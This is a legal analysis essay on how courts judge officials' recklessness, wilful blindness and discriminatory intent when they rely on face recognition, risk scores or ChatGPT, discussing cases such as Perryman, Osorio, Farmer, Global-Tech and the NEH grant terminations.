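A Minnesota detective who also overlooked a tattoo did worse. After an armed robbery at the Mall of America in September 2021, the robbers used a stolen bank card at a Walmart. Detective Andrew Risdall had a still from the store's cameras sent for a face search. The software found no match, but a county analyst thought one of the men resembled Kylese Perryman's booking photo. Risdall compared the two pictures for two or three minutes and put out a statewide alert telling police to pick Perryman up and hold him. A state trooper stopped Perryman for a traffic violation and arrested him because of the alert, and Perryman spent the weekend in jail. Perryman's police profile listed tattoos, but the Walmart footage showed no tattoo on the robber's bare right forearm.

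In *Perryman v. City of Bloomington*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to decide the false arrest claim against Risdall without a trial, and denied him qualified immunity on it. The judge wrote that a jury could find it unreasonable to ignore the tattoos, because comparing them is accepted police practice. A jury could also find for Risdall, since no witness had mentioned a tattoo.

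Two differences in the law explain why Perryman's claim got further than Woodruff's. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where an officer has no probable cause if "minimal further investigation would have exonerated the suspect". The Sixth Circuit has not adopted that rule, and Judge Levy pointed out that it came from a case about an arrest without a warrant, in which the officer ignored evidence of innocence that he knew about. Risdall had no warrant either. When there is no warrant, the judge asks whether the investigation was reasonable, and the claimant does not have to prove what the officer was thinking.

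When police have a warrant, a claimant must therefore prove something close to subjective recklessness, rather than an unreasonable investigation. The usual justification is that a neutral magistrate has checked the officer's reasoning, and it makes sense to reward officers who submit to that check. But a magistrate cannot check a face search that the affidavit does not mention. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that police in Maryland concealed a false face-search result from the court when they sought a warrant for Kimberlee Williams, who then spent six months in jail.

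Risdall did receive immunity for issuing the alert, because no court had yet held that an officer could not issue one like it. The judge still found that arresting Perryman based on the alert violated the Constitution, because the trooper had not made his own finding of probable cause.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

A judge in Kentucky, which is in the same circuit as Michigan, has come much closer to deciding what *Woodruff* left open. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a forged cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software matched the image to an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to the Facebook profile of a man with a different name. Kilmer settled on Osorio. In the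 criminal complaint he wrote that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools" and did not mention the software.

Reports differ on when police arrested Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, but that seems to be the year of the incident at the bank. According to Uniting Now, whose exact dates fit together, police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025, a court released him on bond on 24 January, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May, after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska on the day of the crime.

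In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claim and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at that stage. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He also saw "good reason" to believe no magistrate would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

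The method from *Sykes* shows why the two cases came out differently. Oliver's affidavit would still contain the word of a victim who had spent hours with the suspect, even after a judge added the missing tattoo. If a judge replaced Kilmer's "investigatory tools" with an account of what he did, his affidavit would contain, on Osorio's version, only a match from software that had also matched someone else.

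Osorio's evidence about state of mind is better too. Kilmer had two matches from the software in front of him, and unless they were the same man under two names, at least one was wrong. His department's policy treated a match as a lead that could not establish identity by itself, so if he had read the policy, he also had general notice of the risk. "Investigatory tools" could be ordinary police language, or Kilmer could have chosen the phrase because he expected the magistrate to object to the truth. A jury would have to decide which.

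Osorio's allegations are unproven. At this stage a judge assumes they are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge in *Woodruff* ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Osorio's claim could still fail at the same point. Kilmer can also appeal against the denial of immunity before any trial.

The judges' views on immunity are harder to reconcile than their views on recklessness. Judge Levy thought that an officer needed a warning from a similar case. Judge Meredith found that Kilmer had no immunity, although Kilmer argued that the law was not clearly established, and Uniting Now attributes this to how obvious the mistake was. Courts do allow that reasoning. The Minnesota judge noted in *Perryman* that a general constitutional rule can be enough if it applies "with obvious clarity" to the facts, and the rule that police need probable cause for an arrest is very general. This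 reasoning suits an arrest based on a match alone, but it would be much harder to use against an officer like Oliver, who had a witness and did not see that the witness's choice depended on the search.

The ruling may count as a warning to officers in the Sixth Circuit from now on, because Judge Levy quoted a standard under which decisions of "courts within this circuit" can help to establish the law. Fan (2025) proposes that courts update the probable cause test for arrests that follow big-data identifications, which would give officers everywhere clearer notice.

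### What claimants now plead

Woodruff's lawyers relied heavily on what Oliver had failed to find out, but the lawyers for Robert Dillon, who is suing police in Florida, have concentrated on the information the officers already had. A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and a face search pointed to Dillon, who was 52 and lived on the opposite coast, in Fort Myers. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) describes body-camera video from August 2024 in which a deputy at Dillon's home tells him he is a suspect, after what police called a match. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

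In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". They also accuse the officers of knowingly omitting five facts from the warrant affidavit: the probe image was poor, a search for Dillon's licence plate had found nothing, he lived far away, he had denied the crime, and his features differed from the suspect's. On the lawyers' account, the officers already knew these facts, so the claim does not depend on any duty to investigate. A jury could also consider the facts together. One discrepancy may be easy to overlook, as Judge Levy found with the tattoo, but it is harder to believe that an officer knew all five facts and had no doubts.

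Dillon's lawyers still have to prove what the officers knew. Sometimes the proof comes from an officer's own testimony. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that in a Nevada case, the officer who arrested a man named Killinger after a face match testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration, which he did not have. If he also knew this on the day of the arrest, he was aware of the risk.

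ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* counted Dillon among 15 people in the United States known, as of June 2026, to have been wrongfully arrested in this way. Dillon's attorneys put the number at more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4JAX's report on the same lawsuit. Counts can differ because it is not always clear which cases to include. Perryman's arrest, for example, followed a face search, but the software had found no match and the mistake was entirely human. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) described the case of a 38-year-old Jacksonville man, whom Payne calls Nick and whose ordeal cost him $45,000. The true total is probably higher than either count, because someone whose affidavit says "investigatory tools" may never learn that there was a face search.

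### The jailer who trusts the score

Detectives can compare two photographs and see that they differ, but a jail officer reading a risk score often has no such simple check. In prison cases, courts also ask more directly what the official noticed.

Convicted prisoners in the United States can sue officials who show "deliberate indifference" to their safety. The Supreme Court defined the phrase in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a suit by a transgender woman who said that another prisoner had beaten and raped her after officials placed her in a high-security men's prison. The Court adopted the subjective test for recklessness used in criminal law. The official must know of facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm, and "he must also draw the inference" that the risk exists. An official who should have seen the risk but did not is not liable, although a jury may infer that he did see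 it if it was obvious.

Suppose a prison uses a model to rate how likely new arrivals are to attack other prisoners. It rates one man as low risk, although his file records two assaults in another prison. An officer reads the file and puts him in a cell with an older prisoner, and that night he beats the older man badly. Without the rating, the officer would find it hard to persuade a jury that she had read about two assaults and seen no danger. The wrong rating is her best evidence, because she can say that she noticed the assaults, assumed the software had taken them into account and believed its rating. If the jury accepts this, she knew the facts but did not infer that the older prisoner was in danger, and the injured prisoner loses under *Farmer*.

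As with subjective recklessness generally, the officer's defence is stronger the more she trusts the software. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) discusses the habit of letting a machine's answer replace one's own judgement in policing. A sceptical colleague who wondered about the assaults but followed the score anyway would be more likely to be held liable, although she had thought harder about the prisoner's safety. Telling the trusting officer that the model is sometimes wrong might not change the result. She would then know of a small risk with every low score, but a jury might not accept this as proof that she saw a substantial risk in this one.

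Some American courts avoid the problem for people in jail awaiting trial. The state may not punish these detainees at all, because it has not convicted them. In *Kingsley v. Hendrickson* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a pretrial detainee who complains of excessive force need only show that the force was objectively unreasonable. Lower courts disagree about whether this reasoning extends beyond force. The Second, Fourth, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits have used an objective test for at least some claims that officials failed to protect or treat a detainee, while the Fifth, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh have kept the subjective test.

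The Ninth Circuit's leading case, *Castro v. County of Los Angeles* (2016), resembles the example. Officers had put a drunk man in a cell with a combative one, who beat him severely. The court asked whether a reasonable officer would have recognized the high degree of risk. The claimant had to prove more than negligence, something "akin to reckless disregard", but did not have to prove what the officers themselves had thought.

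Under that test, the officer's sincere trust in the score would not by itself be a defence. The jury would ask whether a reasonable officer who had read about two assaults would have relied on a low rating. The claimant might still lose, for instance if the file contained nothing alarming and the model had a good record, or if every officer in the jail trusted the score, because jurors often judge what is reasonable partly by what is normal. But his lawyers could at least argue about how much the score deserved to be trusted, which under *Farmer* matters mainly as evidence of what the officer believed.

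The split has an odd result within a single circuit. If a cellmate attacks a detainee in Michigan or Kentucky after a wrong score, the objective test applies, but a convicted prisoner attacked after the same score must prove that the officer saw the danger.

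## Wilful blindness: choosing not to find out

An official who never notices a danger is usually not guilty under a test that depends on what she was aware of. The exception is wilful blindness, which applies when someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. The law treats this as knowledge, so it can lead to a conviction even when the offence requires more than recklessness.

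### Drug couriers and deep fryers

Charles Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there, though there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had reason to guess what it held. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict Jewell even if he had not known, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. In *U.S. v. Jewell* (1976), a Ninth Circuit majority approved the instruction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable".

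American lawyers now usually quote the test from a patent dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha had copied everything but the cosmetic features of SEB's deep fryer, working from a model made for sale overseas. Its chief executive, John Sham, knew that such models usually carry no US patent markings. Sham then asked a lawyer whether Pentalpha was free to sell its fryer, but did not tell him that it was a copy. The justices could think of no motive for this omission except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

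In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Such a person "can almost be said to have actually known" the fact. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices rejected that test because a known risk is less than a high probability and indifference takes no active effort. Although this was a civil case, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

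Canadian judges approach the question differently. In *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a case decided by the Supreme Court of Canada, the defendant broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher knife. She was terrified and pretended to agree to a reconciliation and to sex. He knew that she had complained to the police about a similar incident. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he honestly believed that she had consented, but the higher courts convicted him. The Supreme Court said that a person is wilfully blind if he sees the need for an inquiry and declines to make it "because he does not wish to know the truth" (quoted in Alexi). He cannot rely on an honest belief that he has protected by refusing to inquire.

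The idea is older in England, where it emerged around 1860. Judges spoke of a person shutting his eyes to an obvious means of knowledge. *The Ostrich Instruction* (Robbins, 1990) quotes the English scholar Glanville Williams, who confined wilful blindness to a man who suspected the fact, realised that it was probable and "refrained from obtaining the final confirmation". The usual example is a trader who buys suspiciously cheap goods and asks no questions.

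| Test | What the person must have thought | What else the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit in *Jewell* | The fact was highly probable | Ignorance came solely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth |
| U.S. Supreme Court | The fact was highly probable | Deliberate actions to avoid learning it |
| Supreme Court of Canada | There was a need to ask | The person did not ask, because he did not wish to know |
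| Williams, on English law | The fact was probable | The person did not ask, because he wished to remain ignorant |
| Model Penal Code | The fact was highly probable | Nothing more, though a real belief that the fact was untrue is a defence |

The Supreme Court wrote that all the federal appeals courts seemed to agree on its two requirements. Simons (2022) thinks the Court glossed over significant differences, because neither the Model Penal Code nor *Heredia*, a Ninth Circuit decision, requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. Anna, the caseworker who had seen her tool's error rates, therefore risked conviction under the Code even though she had not avoided the truth.

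American courts also disagree about whether a defendant's motive for staying ignorant matters. According to the research abstracts on Surrey Law School's *Alexander Sarch* page, as of 2014 three federal appeal courts (the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits) required that the defendant stayed ignorant to have a defence if prosecuted. The Ninth Circuit and several others required no particular motive. The difference matters a great deal for officials because a drug courier may well be thinking about his trial, but an official who avoids an audit is more likely to be worried about her budget or press coverage. In the Eleventh Circuit, she could argue that she had not been thinking about prosecution.

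### Is it as bad as knowing?

The *Jewell* majority asserted, with little argument, that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Alexander Sarch, a criminal law scholar at Surrey, tries to supply the argument. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), he defends a restrained use of the doctrine, accepting that some wilfully ignorant people are less blameworthy than people who know.

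Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains Sarch's theory behind this, which holds that a person is culpable to the extent that her conduct shows too little regard for interests the law protects. Sarch measures this by the smallest lack of regard that would explain what she did. Someone who suspects that a harmful fact is true acquires a duty to make reasonable inquiries. If she culpably breaches that duty and then goes ahead, aware of the risk, the breach adds to the blame for her recklessness, and the total can equal the blame for acting with knowledge.

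A good enough reason not to ask overrides the duty. Suppose an agency suspects that its model treats one ethnic group unfairly, but could find out only by collecting data on claimants' ethnicity, which the law forbids. Its officials would be choosing ignorance, but on Sarch's theory they would not be as culpable as officials who knew.

Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, doubts that the theory can stay within these limits. One of his objections is about timing. Sarch needs an earlier wrong (not finding out) and a later one (acting anyway), but not finding out is an omission, so it may not happen at a separate time from the act. For example, a caseworker might see a flag, realise that it may be wrong, and stop the claimant's payments without phoning him, though she could have. If not phoning counts as the earlier wrong, the theory treats her ordinary recklessness as knowledge.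 Child's own example is an arsonist who is reckless about whether a building is occupied. He asks whether the law must treat the arsonist as knowing that someone was inside unless the arsonist checked every room.

Sarch can reply that the earlier choice counts only if the person was already planning the later act. Child finds this helpful, but notes that elsewhere in the book Sarch seems to think it is enough that the person "contemplated" the act. The requirement of deliberate action in *Global-Tech* answers the timing objection better, since a caseworker who does not pick up the phone has made no active effort to stay ignorant. But it may also protect people who avoid the truth by doing nothing.

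Child's deeper objection is that wilful ignorance is a different wrong from knowledge, even when it is equally bad. He argues that hiding from a hard decision about whether to break the law is distinct from knowingly making that decision, so a conviction for the knowing offence mislabels what the person did. He adds that the fiction of treating wilful ignorance as knowledge has a greater effect in England than under the Model Penal Code, because English law defines knowledge more strictly, leaving a wider gap between recklessness and knowledge.

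Another objection is that the doctrine lets courts make law in place of legislatures. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, discuss the doctrine in light of the principle that there should be no punishment without a law. If a legislature wrote "knowingly", a court that convicts someone who did not know has arguably changed the statute. Anthony Kennedy took this view in dissent, as a judge in *Jewell* and thirty-five years later as a justice in *Global-Tech*.

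Greenberg suggests that the doctrine may need less defending than Sarch supposes. Ignorance usually excuses people only when it explains what they did. A shopkeeper who buys stolen trainers without asking questions wants a quick profit, and he avoids the truth for the same reason, so his ignorance doesn't explain the purchase. This argument works well for an official who would have gone ahead whatever she learned, but less well for one who avoids an audit because a bad result would oblige her to switch the system off, since her ignorance is what allows her to continue.

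Sarch seems right that some people who avoid the truth deserve as much blame as people who know it. But that does not answer Child's point about labels. The point is especially strong for officials, because a verdict that a manager knowingly took money from honest people is a public statement about how the state behaved and should be true.

### Five ways to avoid the truth about a model

Suppose Denise manages the fraud unit that uses the tool from the earlier example, where about 86% of flagged claimants are honest. She has never seen that figure, but she has started to doubt the tool.

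If Denise is charged with knowingly withholding money from a particular claimant, the prosecutor must show that she thought it highly probable that this man was entitled to his benefit, but her suspicion is about the software. She could be almost certain that half of the flags are wrong and still think any one flagged claimant only as likely as not to be honest. An audit would have told her the error rate, but not whether this man was lying.

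A charge about the tool itself avoids this difficulty. Suppose it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement in the unit's annual report to the legislature, and Denise writes that most flagged claims are fraudulent. She resembles the bank officer in *Spurr* (1899), an early US Supreme Court case, who certified a cheque for more money than the account held. The Court held that an officer breaks the law if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer has the money.

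Before the report is due, a statistician in Denise's office offers to check 200 flagged claims by hand, and she turns him down. To show that she thought the tool was probably bad, the prosecutor would want evidence such as an email from her saying they both knew what he would find. Complaints she had read, or a run of lost appeals, would be weaker evidence. It is uncertain whether a refusal is a "deliberate action". The justices in *Global-Tech* wanted active efforts, but they also cited an Eighth Circuit decision under which it is enough that a person on notice "intentionally failed to investigate". Canadian law directly covers a refusal if she refused because she did not want to know. She will probably claim that she could not spare the staff, so it would matter whether she had paid for similar checks on other systems. Failing to seek legal advice, an issue in Australia's Robodebt scandal,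 also raises the question of whether an omission is enough.

Signing a contract that forbids the agency from testing the software is plainly an action. But the vendor may put that clause in every contract, and Denise may have accepted it because she wanted the product. She may have had no doubts when she signed. The negotiation drafts would show who asked for the clause, and it would look very bad if the agency had. If complaints arrived before a renewal, the renewal would be easier to prosecute than the original contract, because by then she would have had a reason for suspicion.

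Denise could also switch off the logs that record each flag and what happened to the claim afterwards. This is the most obviously deliberate of the five acts, and the system's settings history might show when the change was made and from which account. But people often destroy records to keep the truth from others. If she already knew the tool was bad, she was concealing it, and the prosecutor can use the change as evidence of actual knowledge. It is wilful blindness only if she had not yet looked at the logs and wanted to make sure that she never would. If the vendor shipped the product with logging off, she has done nothing deliberate unless she noticed and left it that way for a reason.

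A vendor's warning has the opposite effect, because it gives her information. If Denise reads a notice that most flags in offices like hers are wrong and then writes her report anyway, the prosecutor hardly needs wilful blindness, since Denise was aware of a high probability that her statement was false. A notice that "results may contain errors" is much weaker evidence, because nearly all software comes with one. If she instead sees the subject line "Urgent: false-positive rate" and leaves the message unopened for six months, the subject line is evidence of what she suspected, and mail records may show that she never opened it. Moving the message to a folder so that nobody would ask about it would be a stronger sign of avoidance than never getting round to it.

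The quota is the hardest of these cases. Denise requires each caseworker to review 60 flagged files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which allows seven and a half minutes per file. A file of 40 pages with 300 words on each would take 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The caseworkers therefore approve the flags without finding the mistakes, and Denise receives no reports of mistakes. Her quota keeps her ignorant, but only by keeping her caseworkers ignorant first. The prosecutor would need evidence that this was its purpose, such as a rejected request for more time in which a caseworker explained what the extra minutes would reveal. A manager who only wanted to clear a backlog does not meet the second part of the test, even if her quota was absurd.

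In a 2024 article listed by Surrey Law School, Sarch describes senior managers who interfere with the flow of information in a company so that no individual ever forms the full guilty mind. He thinks UK criminal law still leaves a gap here, even after a 2023 statute made it easier to attribute a senior manager's crime to a company.

### The clerk who trusted the screen

All five cases depend on Denise having suspected something. Carol, the caseworker, had heard nothing about the tool's accuracy and had no suspicions about it, so she is not wilfully blind under any of the tests.

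This is partly fair, since Denise behaved worse. But in an agency that keeps error rates from its staff, most caseworkers may be like Carol and never need to do anything to avoid the truth. The doctrine also gives a sceptical caseworker a reason to keep her doubts out of her emails, where a prosecutor could find them.

Evidence suggests that people avoid unwelcome facts even when they have only a mild suspicion. In an experiment published in 2007, the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. In one version, participants could see that one choice paid them more, but not whether it hurt the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Many did not click, and fewer people chose the fair split than when they could see both payments from the start.

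The participants were playing for small sums and had no duty to the stranger, so the experiment does not show how often officials behave like this. It does show how narrow the legal test is. The people who did not click knew that their choice *might* hurt someone, but they had no reason to think harm highly probable, as *Global-Tech* requires. An official who would rather not know whether her software makes serious mistakes may also think them possible but not highly probable. She could still be reckless if the risk was substantial and she had no good reason to take it.

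### Going back to the purchase

Perhaps the law could reach more of these cases by tracing the fault back to an earlier decision. Carol may have been innocent when she stopped the payments, but somebody bought the software and put it into use without testing it.

Courts already do something similar with drink. A man too drunk to notice a risk can still count as reckless in many cases, because he chose to get drunk. But he also caused the harm himself, and drink explains why he could not see the risk. Denise may have bought the software, while Carol stopped the payments, so tracing the fault back to the purchase might support a case against Denise but not against Carol. The purchase also did not stop Denise from testing the tool later. She could have done so on any working day, which raises again Child's difficulty about when the earlier wrong took place.

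In another respect, software purchases suit the theory better than Child's own examples. He worries that the earlier choice and the later act may be too loosely connected, unless the person was already planning the act when she chose not to find out. A manager who buys a fraud-detection tool has normally written down her plans for it in a business case or tender. If she wrote there that payments will stop when the tool flags a claim, there is little doubt that she intended the later stops.

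The remaining question is what she was thinking when she bought the tool. If she believed it was probably bad and arranged the purchase to avoid a test, she was wilfully blind then. In that case, tracing is useful mainly because it lets the prosecutor rely on her state of mind at the time of purchase. If she merely saw a risk and took it, she was reckless.

In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) would go further in some of these cases. He worries about lawyers, accountants and other professionals who have an incentive to stay ignorant of a client's fraud but never consciously try to. He proposes that a person who recklessly fails to inform herself at least twice, and then acts recklessly, should count as having known. Denise might qualify if she skipped the trial before launch and the review a year later, and then ordered more payments stopped. Child points out that the failures are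 hard to count. A manager who ignored the same doubt for a year might have failed once, or once for every report she signed.

Sarch also suggests that careless ignorance followed by a careless act could count as recklessness. This would cover the most common kind of bad purchase, in which nobody thought about testing. But it would treat people who never noticed a risk as if they had noticed it and carried on, and Child thinks this stretches the theory much further than treating recklessness as knowledge does. He also warns that it might catch many people, such as a police officer who carelessly fails to look into a situation that might become violent.

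A safer approach would be to trace the fault back without increasing it. A manager who was reckless when she deployed the tool could then be guilty of an offence of recklessness when it harms the people it was bound to be used on, but not of one that requires knowledge. A manager who was merely careless would be liable only where carelessness is enough. This would still treat her state of mind when she bought the tool as her state of mind when it caused harm, which is a fiction. Child would prefer new offences that openly cover both the earlier failure and the later harm, as some corporate "failure to prevent" offences do. A prosecutor could then charge Denise with putting an untested tool into use and harming honest claimants, without having to treat her ignorance as knowledge.

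## Intent: when an official says the model made the choice

Knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness all concern what an official was aware of, while other rules concern why she acted. A public body may refuse a woman a grant, but not because she is a woman. If an official accused of discrimination says that the model made the choice, courts can reject that excuse fairly easily, but they have much more trouble when she says she never meant the model to choose on a discriminatory ground.

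### Acting through a blameless intermediary

Criminal courts have long dealt with people who get someone else to carry out the act. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English case, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to be involved.

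This rule is called innocent agency. The law treats a person who causes a blameless intermediary to commit a criminal act as having committed it herself. The Model Penal Code applies the rule to anyone who, with the state of mind the offence requires, causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. A prosecutor may not need the rule when the intermediary is a machine, since someone who kills with a gun is plainly the killer. But the comparison with the boy is useful because a model, unlike a gun, may do something that nobody planned.

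In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) draw on innocent agency to trace responsibility through AI systems. They give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further AI agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. They argue that such a general request obscures the link between the user and the copying.

Innocent agency can't supply the guilty mind that the user lacked. It makes the intermediary's act the principal's own, but the principal must have the guilty mind herself. The mother wanted her baby dead, whereas the user only wanted a report. An official who tells a model to reject every woman has the intent and commits the act through the model. If she asks for something lawful and the model rejects the women anyway, she may have committed the act without the intent.

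### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law requires that intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a verbal skills test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate equal protection, and that the claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose.

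The Court explained what it meant by purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, kept losing jobs to men with lower scores. The legislators must have known that the priority would hurt women, but the justices held that this knowledge did not amount to purpose. The legislators had to have acted at least in part "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

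The test for discriminatory purpose is stricter than the test for oblique intention in English criminal law, because an official can be certain that a policy will exclude women without having that purpose.

Officials seldom admit to a discriminatory purpose, so judges infer it. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed useful evidence, including how unequal the results were, the events leading up to the decision and any departure from normal procedure. That purpose need not be the only one behind the decision. If the claimant proves that race was a motivating factor, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

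### The humanities grants

Over three days in April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Judge McMahon's opinion for the federal trial court in Manhattan, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), describes how two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, chose the grants.

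President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The order did not define the term, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, began by searching the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color) and "Gay". He ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual", according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group.

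NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

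ChatGPT labeled as related to DEI a history of how the plastics industry changed building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the preservation of old Boston Pops broadcasts. It gave the same label to a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, explaining that the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the termination list. The government ended 1,057 grants because it had identified them as related to DEI.

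The grant holders sued. The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and Fox testified that its answers were only an "intermediary step". The judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Under her test, once the government acts officially on classifications that an AI system produced, the Constitution treats them as "the Government's own".

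Fox both set the criterion and adopted the model's answers, but other officials may do only one of these. Carol, the caseworker who stops payments when a flag appears, adopts answers based on a criterion that somebody else set. A manager may set the criterion and never see an answer. Under the judge's test, the classification belongs to the government in all these cases. Which employee did what need not matter, because the grant holders sued the agencies, and sued the DOGE employees only in their official capacities. A prosecutor, or a claimant seeking damages from Fox himself, would still have to prove what he intended.

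ChatGPT's mistakes did not help the government either. Ben, the caseworker who misunderstood his tool's accuracy, had a defence because he honestly believed something false about the claimant, but this case depended on the government's reason for acting. The judge cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a city demoted a police officer because it wrongly thought he was backing a candidate for mayor. The Supreme Court let him sue because the city had acted from a forbidden motive, despite its mistake. Similarly, a government that sets out to defund an idea violates the First Amendment when it cancels a grant that it wrongly thinks expresses that idea.

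The ruling on race and sex is more open to challenge. The judge treated the terminations as explicit classifications, which the government must justify whatever its motives were, so she did not apply the purpose test from *Davis* and *Feeney*. She relied on Fox's search terms, ChatGPT's explanations and Fox's testimony, where he agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." But Fox had sorted projects by subject, and a historian of any race can make a film about Colfax. The government denied that it had classified anyone by a protected characteristic. If the appeal judges distinguish sorting topics from sorting people, the grant holders would probably have to prove discriminatory purpose. Fox's testimony would help them do that, and the decision would not affect the First Amendment ruling.

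In the same opinion, the judge also had to consider intent in the stricter sense. Fox, his colleague and the head of the NEH had used Signal, a messaging app, and their messages had been automatically deleted. The court could impose its most severe penalties only if they had meant to deprive the other side of evidence. She found that the plaintiffs had not proved this. The officials knew that the messages would vanish, but that did not show they had chosen the app for that reason. She still criticised the government for failing to keep its records.

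The judge ordered the government to rescind the terminations. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to make them, a separate ground from intent. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still pending when that page was last updated in late August. Other appeal judges may be less receptive to the First Amendment argument. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges hearing an Illinois charity's case in November 2026 questioned whether cuts to its education grants were viewpoint discrimination.

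### A neutral question with an unequal answer

Fox's prompt named the thing that the government wanted to stop funding. An official who asks a neutral question is much harder to judge.

Suppose Edward hires caseworkers for a county. He gives a model 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and asks which applicants are likely to stay for five years. The model marks down anyone with a career gap, which 40% of the women and 10% of the men have, often because they were raising children.

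| | No career gap | Career gap | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recommended | 240 of 300 | 40 of 200 | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Men recommended | 360 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 370 of 500 (74%) |

The model treats men and women with the same history identically. It recommends 80% of applicants without a career gap and 20% of those with one. The gap is a proxy, meaning a neutral fact correlated with a protected trait, and it lowers the women's success rate by 18 percentage points.

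If Edward never notices the pattern, he has no discriminatory purpose. If a colleague shows him the table and he keeps using the model because he wants to reduce staff turnover, he still lacks that purpose, like the Massachusetts legislators in *Feeney*. He violates the Constitution if he keeps using it because he would rather hire men. The table is the same in all three versions, so a woman who sues him needs other evidence of his purpose.

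A pattern of decisions has sometimes been enough to prove intent. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco officials refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners and gave them to nearly all the others who applied. Hostility to the Chinese was the only plausible explanation. A model can produce an equally stark pattern that no official intended, so such a pattern is weaker evidence of intent when officials rely on a model. Similarly, a false sentence in a police report is weaker evidence that the officer lied if software wrote the sentence.

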